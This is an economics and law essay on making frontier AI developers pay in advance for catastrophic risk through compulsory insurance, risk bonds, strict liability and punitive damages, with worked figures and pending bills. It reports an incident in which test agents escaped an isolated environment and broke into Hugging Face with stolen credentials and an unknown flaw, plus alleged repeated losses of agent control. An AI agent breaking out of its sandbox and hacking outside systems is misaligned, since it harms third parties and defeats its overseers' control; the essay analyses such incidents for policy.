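# Insurance Premiums and Risk Bonds as a Price on Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI Training

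## Why the risk is not already in the developer's costs

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. Their work could cause very large losses to people who have no dealings with them, for instance if a model attacked a power grid. Lawyers, economists and insurers have proposed making developers pay for this risk in advance, through compulsory liability insurance, bonds that forfeit money after a defined accident, or fees to the state. The case for these proposals is that a developer pays the full cost of its chips, electricity and staff but only a small part of the cost of the risk to outsiders, so it will tend to spend too little on reducing that risk.

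### Externalities and how to price them

Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on people who had no part in the decision to undertake it an externality. The usual example is factory smoke. The owner weighs wages and coal against sales, while the neighbours pay for the extra laundry and doctor's visits. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats AI risk in the same way, as a market failure in which firms neither measure the risk properly nor put a price on the part that falls on others.

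Ordinary business caution does not make a developer account for losses that fall on other people. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is the investor's dislike of that spread. E(X) and σ(X) both describe the investor's own returns, so however large λ is, a loss to someone else does not lower the investment's value to the investor unless the investor has to pay for it.

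The two classic ways to make a firm bear the cost of the harm it causes are a corrective tax and liability. A corrective tax, which the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, charges the firm a sum equal to the harm. Where the harm is only a possibility, the right sum is the expected yearly loss, found by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly probability and adding the results. The firm pays this every year, whether or not an accident occurs. Under liability, the firm pays nothing until harm occurs and then compensates the victims. In theory, both give the firm the same incentive. A firm with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 billion court judgment should count that as a cost of $1 million a year, just as it would a $1 million tax bill. Liability also requires less work from the state, since a court measures the damage afterwards and no official has to estimate the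 probability beforehand, but it needs a defendant who can pay.

### When the loss exceeds the firm's assets

A firm is judgment-proof when it has fewer assets than the damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to behaviour, using a model with very few parts. A firm chooses a level of care that costs it x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes a fixed loss L. The best level of care for society as a whole makes the sum

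x + p(x)L

as small as possible, which happens at the point where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If the law makes the firm pay for any harm it causes, a firm rich enough to pay L faces the same sum and picks the same level of care. But a firm whose assets A are smaller than L cannot lose more than A. Assuming that it cares only about averages and has no special dislike of risk, it minimises

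x + p(x)A

instead. It acts as if the loss were the smaller of L and A. Someone with $30,000, in Shavell's illustration, treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability no differently from one that creates $30,000.

The firm then takes too little care. The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes, and a firm with few enough assets takes none. It also undertakes some activities it should not, because it weighs their benefit against x + p(x)A instead of x + p(x)L. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The problem is milder where the law excuses firms that have taken due care, because a firm can then avoid all liability by taking that care.

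Hypothetical figures illustrate how large the distortion could be for a frontier developer. Suppose the developer has assets of $50 billion and its training creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss to outsiders. Its engineers have found a safety measure that would halve that probability and cost $200 million a year.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
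| Expected loss a year at 0.1% | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Expected loss a year at 0.05% | $500 million | $25 million |
| Yearly value of halving the probability | $500 million | $25 million |
| Net yearly gain from the measure at $200 million | $300 million | −$175 million |

The developer rejects the measure because its assets would have to reach $400 billion before the measure paid for itself. A developer need not be ignorant or callous to make this choice, and it may agree with every number in the table. The same problem distorts the decision to train at all. A programme that earns $300 million a year looks worthwhile to a developer whose expected cost is $50 million, but if those earnings are the programme's whole benefit, it leaves the world $700 million a year worse off.

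A tax equal to the expected loss would correct both decisions. The developer would owe $1 billion a year without the measure and $500 million with it, so it would spend the $200 million, and it would drop the programme that earns only $300 million. The main attraction of charging in advance is that the developer could afford the tax, which comes to 2% of its assets, whereas it could never pay for the trillion-dollar loss. Shavell makes a related argument against barring firms with few assets. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage at worst but only about $100,000 on average, and a rule requiring its owner to hold $2 million would exclude owners who were willing and able to pay the $100,000.

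Besides legal liability, a developer that causes an accident may lose customers, its share price may fall and its managers may lose their jobs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that such market pressure supplements liability, but mainly for small risks and for accidents that injure a company's own customers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and has an interest in the conclusion that insurance is needed.) Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so commercial penalties are capped in much the same way as damages. Conscience and the fear of prison have no such cap and may weigh heavily with some executives, but Trout also lists pressures that weaken caution, such as the race for market share, the hope of a government rescue and the overconfidence of founders. The $25 million in the table is therefore an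 imprecise measure of a developer's incentives, but conscience would have to be a very strong motive to raise it to $500 million.

### Three instruments and the problem they share

Under liability insurance, the developer pays a yearly premium. When the developer is liable, the insurer pays the victims with its own money, up to a maximum called the policy limit.

A catastrophe bond raises money from outside investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how one would work for AI. Investors would pay into a separate legal entity, which would keep the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them enough interest to make the risk worthwhile. If an accident met the bond's written condition, called the trigger, the entity would release the money for payouts and the investors would lose some or all of it.

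With an assurance bond, the developer deposits its own money before training and gets it back if no defined harm has occurred by a set date. "Risk bond" is the general name for both kinds.

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Shavell calculates that a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on others. For the developer in the example, the share is 95%. Full cover, at a premium equal to the expected loss, would cost it $1 billion a year, of which $950 million would cover losses that others would otherwise bear. This is why most serious proposals make insurance compulsory.

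Compulsory insurance creates moral hazard, which is the weakening of a party's incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose the law requires the developer to buy the full $1 trillion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has adopted the safety measure, the premium is the same either way, so the measure, which was worth $25 million to the developer before, is now worth nothing to it. If the insurer can check, adopting the measure cuts the premium by $500 million, and the developer adopts it. Shavell proves that compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care when insurers can observe care and to no care when they cannot. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) also finds that the effect on care depends on what insurers can observe. Even when insurers cannot observe care, compulsory cover is useful if premiums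 match expected losses on average, because a developer that must pay for the expected loss will not start a programme whose benefits are smaller than its costs, including that loss.

The value of insurance as a safety measure depends heavily on inspection. Insurers can easily verify that a customer has installed a device, but not that it has trained its staff well, an example Shavell gives for the nuclear utility. They can reduce this problem by leaving part of each loss with the customer or by refusing to cover customers who ignore their standards. Catastrophe bonds create the same moral hazard, with investors in the insurer's place, so AI Frontiers proposes making the developer's interest payments rise and fall with an independent rating of its safety. An assurance bond avoids moral hazard because the developer loses its own deposit. But a developer can't deposit more than it owns or can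 borrow, and a bond from the developer in the example could hardly cover more than a twentieth of the loss.

### Harm before anything is sold

The more familiar harms from AI arise at the deployment stage, after a company has put a model into use. In November 2025, for example, seven families sued developers over chatbots that, the families said, had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Harm can also arise at the training stage, while the company is still training or testing the model. There was little risk of this when models only produced text for a researcher to read, but developers now train and test agents, which are models that run programs, use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. These agents work on real computers, and an agent that gets past the barriers around those computers can reach other people's computers.

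In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on the models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI said publicly that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The attack lasted for days. OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it, according to the Reuters account in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes a later technical report in which the company traced the agents' behaviour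 back to its research environment more than two months before the break-in. Because the break-in happened during testing, holding back a release would not have prevented it.

The known damage was modest. The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. Hugging Face still had to rebuild systems, replace credentials across its services and bring in outside forensic experts, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. OpenAI found that its agents had also breached four other services.

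Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in late July. The $100 million does not measure Hugging Face's loss, because Delangue was asking for transparency and infrastructure in place of damages, as TechSpot noted. OpenAI slowed its research and spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation. Experts valued that chip time at between $4 million and $15 million for Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. Developers therefore do bear some costs, but OpenAI's went on its own systems and reputation, and Forlini adds that the chip time may have come out of the existing research budget.

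The lawsuits that followed would do little to make OpenAI bear the victims' costs. In September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which is close to how an economist would describe the problem. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group asked for a court order against future break-ins. California's attorney general sued in November, seeking court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Neither the profits nor the penalties depend on what the break-in cost Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI reported losing control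 of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted one violation for each, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, though courts can count many violations in a single incident. No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and Anthropic did find three cases of its own.

OpenAI could easily have paid for a loss of this size, so the judgment-proof problem did not affect the outcome. Hugging Face bore the costs because nobody had arranged beforehand for anyone else to bear them. Ticong, in *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, asks who should pay when one company's experiment makes work for another that never agreed to take part. For small losses, a working claims system would be enough. The developer's limited assets begin to matter only when losses are thousands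 of times larger. The market is least likely to help with harm from training, because the victims are not customers and cannot take their business elsewhere.

### Losses that money cannot repair

A loss may be enormous and still compensable. A trillion dollars is more than any insurer has, and according to AI Frontiers, an AI catastrophe could strain even the reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. But if the loss consists of wrecked equipment, stolen money and months of lost production, governments and investors could in principle raise the sum over some years, and the victims would still be alive to receive it. Deaths are harder to compensate. Courts do award money to bereaved families, and an insurer can include those awards in a premium, but no one supposes that the money leaves the families as well off as before.

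Compensation would be impossible if an AI system caused human extinction. There would be no claimants and no court, so the developer would not pay even the $50 billion that the judgment-proof calculation counts as its loss, and a policy or bond that promised to pay out in that event would be worthless. Some people who take this outcome seriously ask for something other than money. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and another developer to freeze the development of advanced AI, arguing that the companies have no realistic way to stop the catastrophes their own executives predict.

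A corrective tax could cover extinction in theory, because the developer pays it beforehand, but an official would have to put a dollar value on human extinction. Insurance and bonds can affect that risk only indirectly. According to AI Frontiers, the safety standards attached to catastrophe bonds might also make the very worst cases less likely. That is plausible where the same precaution works against both smaller accidents and the worst cases. For example, a stronger barrier around the test computers would have protected Hugging Face and would also hinder a far more dangerous agent. It is much less plausible for a precaution that matters only in the worst case. An insurer whose policy is capped at $10 billion pays the same amount whether an accident does $20 billion of damage or kills everyone, so it has no financial reason to offer a discount for a precaution that prevents only the second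 outcome.

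## What a developer would have to pay for

A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable, so its premium leaves out losses that victims could not recover in court. The developer in the earlier example creates an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If victims could recover only a fifth of that, an insurer selling unlimited cover would expect to pay out $200 million a year and would have no reason to charge for the other $800 million. Making insurance compulsory would not change this. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that premiums stop tracking risk wherever gaps in the law, new legal protections or weak enforcement let companies escape liability for the harm they cause.

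### Carelessness, defects and dangerous activities

In the United States, the rules come mainly from tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, and they differ from state to state. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, victims must prove that the developer took less than reasonable care and that this caused their loss. This is hard to prove for frontier AI because courts have few settled practices to compare the developer against, and the developer holds the records of how it trained and tested the model. A court can order the developer to hand over documents, but victims may need years and expensive experts to make sense of them. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, calls the burden on victims impossible, which is too strong given that courts can order disclosure.

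Under a negligence rule, a developer also owes nothing for harm that happens despite reasonable care. Suppose the developer in the example adopts the $200 million safety measure and a court would consider that careful enough. The developer would not be liable for the remaining $500 million of yearly expected loss. An insurer would charge only for the chance that a jury found the developer careless anyway. The developer would also ignore the $500 million when deciding whether to train the model at all.

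Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Under strict product liability, the manufacturer owes compensation however careful it was. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) recounts that this form spread across the United States after 1964, when the American Law Institute, a private body that drafts model legal rules, included it in a restatement of tort law. Victims still have to show a defect, and courts are still working out whether AI software is a product. *AI as a Product*, from UIC Law Library, reports that in Garcia v. Character.AI, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a child's suicide, the court let a product liability claim go ahead and held that the app could be a product. It is also hard to define a defect in a general-purpose model, because a model that explains a chemical reaction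 to a poisoner may be working exactly as it does for a chemistry student.

Some activities carry strict liability with no need to show a defect. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and create large risks for others even when done carefully. Someone injured by blasting has to prove only that the blasting caused the injury. Weil puts the development of frontier AI in the same class. The comparison is easier to defend for training, which a handful of companies do, than for everyday use of the models, which is now very common. Under this rule, the developer in the example would owe compensation whether or not it had adopted the safety measure, so a premium could reflect the whole $1 billion without the measure,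 or the remaining $500 million with it.

### Causation, misuse and harm before release

Even strict liability requires proof of who caused the harm. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public registry of software, to pause new signups. Independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents because some packages had "oai" in their names and the code looked machine-written, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. A court would want stronger evidence, since anyone can put "oai" in a package's name. Weil and Arnold expect that AI harms will generally be traceable to particular systems. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this, but much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own records, and a developer could avoid paying if its agent hid its tracks well.

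When a criminal uses a model to do harm, the developer can argue that the criminal is responsible, and courts often accept this argument unless the crime was foreseeable. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned in a statement to senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. A pending case, St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings, will test developers' liability for misuse on a small scale. A woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexual images at the request of users. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), she sued only the company that made the tool, on grounds that include negligence and strict product liability. If the largest plausible losses come from misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon, most of the insurance premium depends on whether the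 developer would be liable for those losses.

Developers can also shift liability to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright quotes one provider's terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An injured person who didn't sign the contract can still sue the developer, but the developer may then be able to recover the money from the customer. The cost then falls on a firm that may have few assets and cannot retrain the model.

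Negligence law applies to harm during training or testing as it does to harm from any other activity, but product liability developed around goods that a manufacturer sells, and nobody has bought a model that is still in the laboratory. Strict liability for dangerous activities fits better because it does not depend on a sale. Congress could also define products more broadly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs a system for their own commercial use. That might cover a model under test, although victims would still need a ground of liability such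 as defective design.

### Weil's charge for near misses

None of these rules covers a loss too large for anyone to compensate. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such losses, including human extinction. It proposes charging developers for them before they happen, through punitive damages, which courts add to compensation. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct, but Weil would use them to put a price on the risk.

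The proposal combines two changes to current law, which *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes as too dependent on provable negligence and too restrictive about punitive damages. A developer whose model caused harm would compensate the victims under strict liability. If the same conduct had also created a risk of uncompensable harm, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L its cost, q the probability of a near miss and D the punitive damages for each near miss. The developer faces the right expected cost when

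qD = pL, or D = pL/q.

Suppose training a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss. Punitive damages for a near miss would then be $100 billion, which makes the developer's expected payment $1 billion as well. A precaution that halved both probabilities would reduce the expected catastrophic loss and the developer's expected payment by $500 million each.

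Most accidents would not lead to punitive damages, because Weil would allow them only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. A chatbot libeling someone would probably not qualify, but the Hugging Face break-in might, because better containment helps prevent both small and large accidents.

Weil concedes that developers might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. In the example, a developer that halved only the chance of a near miss would still save $500 million. The expected catastrophic loss would stay at $1 billion, and there would be half as many near misses to serve as warnings. A court that knew the new probability would raise the damages to $200 billion, which would eliminate the saving, but a court sees only one accident and cannot directly observe how often such accidents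 would happen. Weil would therefore give heavy weight to elasticity, meaning how far the uninsurable risk falls when the chance of the smaller harm falls. That is sensible, but the court would also have to estimate the elasticity.

Small changes in the court's beliefs would greatly change the award. The table keeps the $10 trillion loss and the 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, assumes the developer has $50 billion in assets, and leaves out ordinary compensation.

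| Court's estimate of the catastrophe's probability | Punitive damages for each near miss | Most the developer could pay | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |

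Expert witnesses could defend any row of this table. Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand, and Weil's punitive damages need a very similar measurement. Unlike a tax official, a court can study how a real accident happened and how close it came to something worse, and it has to do this only for developers that have had an accident. But it would still be guessing at the probability of an event that has never occurred.

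American constitutional law is another obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times compensatory damages would be constitutional. A near miss that did $100 million of damage would therefore support punitive damages of about $1 billion, a hundredth of what Weil's formula requires. A legislature could authorise larger awards, but courts might strike them down.

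Punitive damages for near misses would greatly increase the developer's expected liability even though its assets limit what it can pay. If the law charged only for the catastrophe itself, the developer would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $5 million. With punitive damages for near misses, it would face a 1 in 100 chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million. That is half the right figure, but a hundred times the $5 million. The charge would reach the full $1 billion if near misses had at least a 1 in 50 chance, because the damages for each would then be no more than $50 billion. Weil's method works best for risks that give frequent small warnings, and it does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without any.

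Insurance could in principle supply the missing money. The framework Weil presented in a February 2026 talk, advertised by Harvard College (2026), would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. But American states disagree about whether a firm may insure against punitive damages. California and New York generally forbid it, on the reasoning that a punishment loses its force when someone else pays. Where that rule applies, the premium would include none of the $100 billion. The reasoning is weaker for Weil's damages, which act as a price and can still discourage carelessness when an insurer pays them, provided the insurer charges careless developers more. Legislators who adopted his plan would need to explicitly permit this coverage, and probably require it.

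### Trout's cap

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) starts from what insurers could plausibly cover and proposes a special regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, a link to biological or nuclear weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. Liability would be strict, exclusive and capped, as in the nuclear power industry.

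Strict liability here removes most defences, though the developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it. Exclusive liability means that victims could claim only from the developer, not from the businesses that used its model or supplied its computers. This reduces litigation and accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Without exclusive liability, an insurer that covered the developer, its cloud provider and a hundred of its customers would face claims from all of them after the same accident.

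The cap has a large effect on the price. With a cap K, the expected payout for a single possible accident is

p × min(L, K).

Trout mentions $200 billion as a possible cap. The expected payout would then be $20 million for the $10 trillion loss with a 1 in 10,000 chance, or 2% of the expected loss. For the $1 trillion loss with a 0.1% yearly chance, it would be $200 million, or 20%. The discount is therefore greatest for the developers whose accidents could be largest. A capped premium also gives them little reason to make a $10 trillion accident less severe unless the loss would fall below $200 billion.

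Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays. If the law sets the cap well above the developer's assets and requires insurance up to that amount, the developer's costs will reflect more of the loss than before. This is a good answer to anyone who compares the cap with liability that is unlimited only on paper. In the example, $200 billion of insurance would be four times the developer's assets. Trout also argues that the premium for unlimited coverage would be prohibitive, and that frontier AI may also benefit outsiders in ways developers are not paid for.

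His claim about safety spending is more doubtful. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would bring little extra care and would mainly reduce AI development, but he gives no data for the figure. The $200 million safety measure is a counterexample, if measures like it exist. Under a $200 billion cap, the measure would reduce the developer's expected payout by only $100 million, so the developer would reject it. The cap would have to reach $400 billion for the measure to break even. Less development is also the right result when a training programme's costs to the world exceed its benefits, including those to outsiders.

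Trout's regime applies to near misses but adds no charge for the catastrophe that did not happen. An accident that did $100 million of damage and could easily have done $10 trillion would cost the developer and its insurer about $100 million. An insurer can estimate that amount more easily than Weil's $100 billion, but the lower figure leaves out most of the danger.

### The case against wider liability

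Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, doubts that courts set prices well. Ball points to the 1980s, when expanding liability contributed to a panic in the American insurance market. Vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and others could not afford insurance, and some could not get it. If the law made insurance compulsory for frontier developers, a similar panic would amount to a ban on training. Ball adds that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents, and that juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Roughly half the money in tort cases goes to lawyers and other expenses, while the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85% to victims.

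Wasteful legal costs are bad for victims, but they hardly weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, since the developer pays the full sum whoever receives it. Unpredictable awards are a more serious problem for pricing. An insurer that cannot predict what juries will do increases the loading, the part of a premium above the expected loss, and the developer cannot learn from that increase which precautions would help. Weil and Arnold reply that excessive litigation is least likely when the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as it is with extreme harms. Their reply addresses the number of lawsuits better than the size of awards.

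Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that passed would receive protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply. Several of these bodies could compete, with safeguards against lowering standards to attract developers.

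This would remove misuse losses from the premium whether or not it made misuse less likely. If misuse accounted for $600 million of a $1 billion expected loss, the premium would reflect only the remaining $400 million. The certifier's rules would have to replace the premium as the incentive to prevent misuse. Weil and Arnold object that granting protection in return for light requirements, such as disclosure and outside verification, would leave companies little reason to take precautions beyond those the rules list. The objection has less force against Ball's plan because his heightened standard asks for more than disclosure. But a certified developer would still save nothing on misuse claims by inventing a precaution that its certifier had not required. Ordinary tort law would still apply to harm like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no misuse by a customer.

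Others accept liability but would give it a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disputes this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a narrower exemption than Ball's. PYMNTS reports that her bill would protect developers that publish key facts about a model, but only when licensed professionals such as doctors and engineers use the model.

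### Bills and drafts

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, and the proposal closest to Weil's strict liability is a model bill for the states. The Future of Life Institute published it in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's summary sets these terms:

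- The harm must include at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months.
- The model must be general-purpose, capable of catastrophic harm and trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
- Any developer in the chain that produced the model may have to pay the full amount and then recover shares from the others.
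- A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, remains liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years.
- Contracts that make others reimburse a frontier developer are void, and victims can sue for six years after discovering their injury.

These terms, as the Future of Life Institute lists them, include no cap, compulsory insurance or punitive damages. Even under strict liability, the developer's assets would therefore limit what victims could recover at the scale of loss the bill addresses. Because of the threshold, victims of an accident that did $900 million of property damage might have to prove negligence, while victims of one that did $1 billion would not. The bill covers all catastrophic harm that a developer's model causes, apparently including harm during a test. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products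 Liability Act* (2026), deals with defective models. Neither bill has legal force until a state enacts it.

US Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft on 18 March 2026 that would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, and would make contracts that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) says the draft appears to be part of a negotiation between Congress and the White House over a national AI framework. The White House has favoured voluntary commitments, and MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

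A House discussion draft from June would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, but leave general consumer protection and civil rights statutes in place, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A state law that imposed strict liability on development might therefore be overridden. The related FRONTIER Act, which members introduced on 23 July, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Those duties could help victims prove negligence, but they do not themselves make anyone pay for the harm.

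The Hugging Face break-in turned attention to agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for the product liability standards that other manufacturers face (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced the next day with Senator Chris Murphy, is narrower. It covers only hacking and requires fault. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but failed to install reasonable safeguards. A company testing its own agents could be both operator and developer, so the bill could cover harm that occurs before release.

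On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft, released another draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

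Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company confirmed on 16 October, would instead let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* also reports requirements for testing and independent evaluation, but no new right to compensation. The draft would override some state laws.

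After winning both chambers in the November elections, Democrats began preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January, but any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Courts may change liability law without Congress, as they did after 1964. The American Law Institute, whose restatement led to that change, now has a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

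## Estimating losses that have never happened

Once the law has settled which losses a developer must pay for, an insurer has to estimate how likely those losses are and how large they could be. The earlier example assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. A real insurer could not look that figure up, because no known accident at a frontier developer has cost outsiders even $1 billion. Insurers use catastrophe models to price some disasters they have never seen, such as a great earthquake under a particular city.

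### How a catastrophe model works

Car insurers can count last year's claims and expect next year's to be similar. Severe hurricanes are too rare for that, so insurers simulate them. The modeller starts with the hazard, generating thousands of possible storms from weather records and physics and giving each a yearly probability. The modeller then lists the exposure, meaning the insured buildings with their locations and values. Engineers estimate vulnerability, the share of a building's value that a given wind speed would destroy. Finally, the modeller applies the terms of each policy and adds up what the insurer would pay.

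The result is a distribution of losses. Suppose the modeller simulates 10,000 years of storms. The average of the 10,000 yearly losses is the expected annual loss, and the insurer should expect a loss larger than the hundredth-largest about once a century. Insurers use such figures, often the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, to decide how much to hold in reserve.

For frontier AI, the hazard is the hardest part to estimate. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) call the lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI, since insurers normally estimate risk from the damage that similar events have done. Hurricane models depend less on a long record, because modelers can use physics to describe storms that nobody has seen and to work out how strong they can get. No comparable theory predicts how often an agent will break out of a test environment or how much damage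 it will then do. The Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents at OpenAI provide some data, but mostly on how often small accidents happen.

Any record also goes out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. That is an eightfold increase over a twelve-month policy, so an insurer that tested a developer's best model in January could be covering a very different one by December. Scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, rose at a similar speed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of them in early 2025 and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% later that year. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos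 Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

Unlike storms, criminals look for the weakest targets and change their methods when defenders improve. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. Ransom payments are also unstable, and in one industry survey the average halved between 2024 and 2025. An agent in training can also search for weak points, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

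Exposure and vulnerability are easier to estimate. Carpenter et al. point out that a bioweapon or a massive cyberattack would do the kinds of damage that insurers already study in scenarios without AI. An insurer could therefore assume that the attack took place and use parts of its pandemic and cyber models to estimate the losses. The estimate would still depend heavily on how quickly the victims recover. In a 2026 terrorism exercise that included an attack on a large cloud provider, the US Treasury told insurers to assume that service would return within 168 hours. Their loss estimates would have been very different for a month-long outage.

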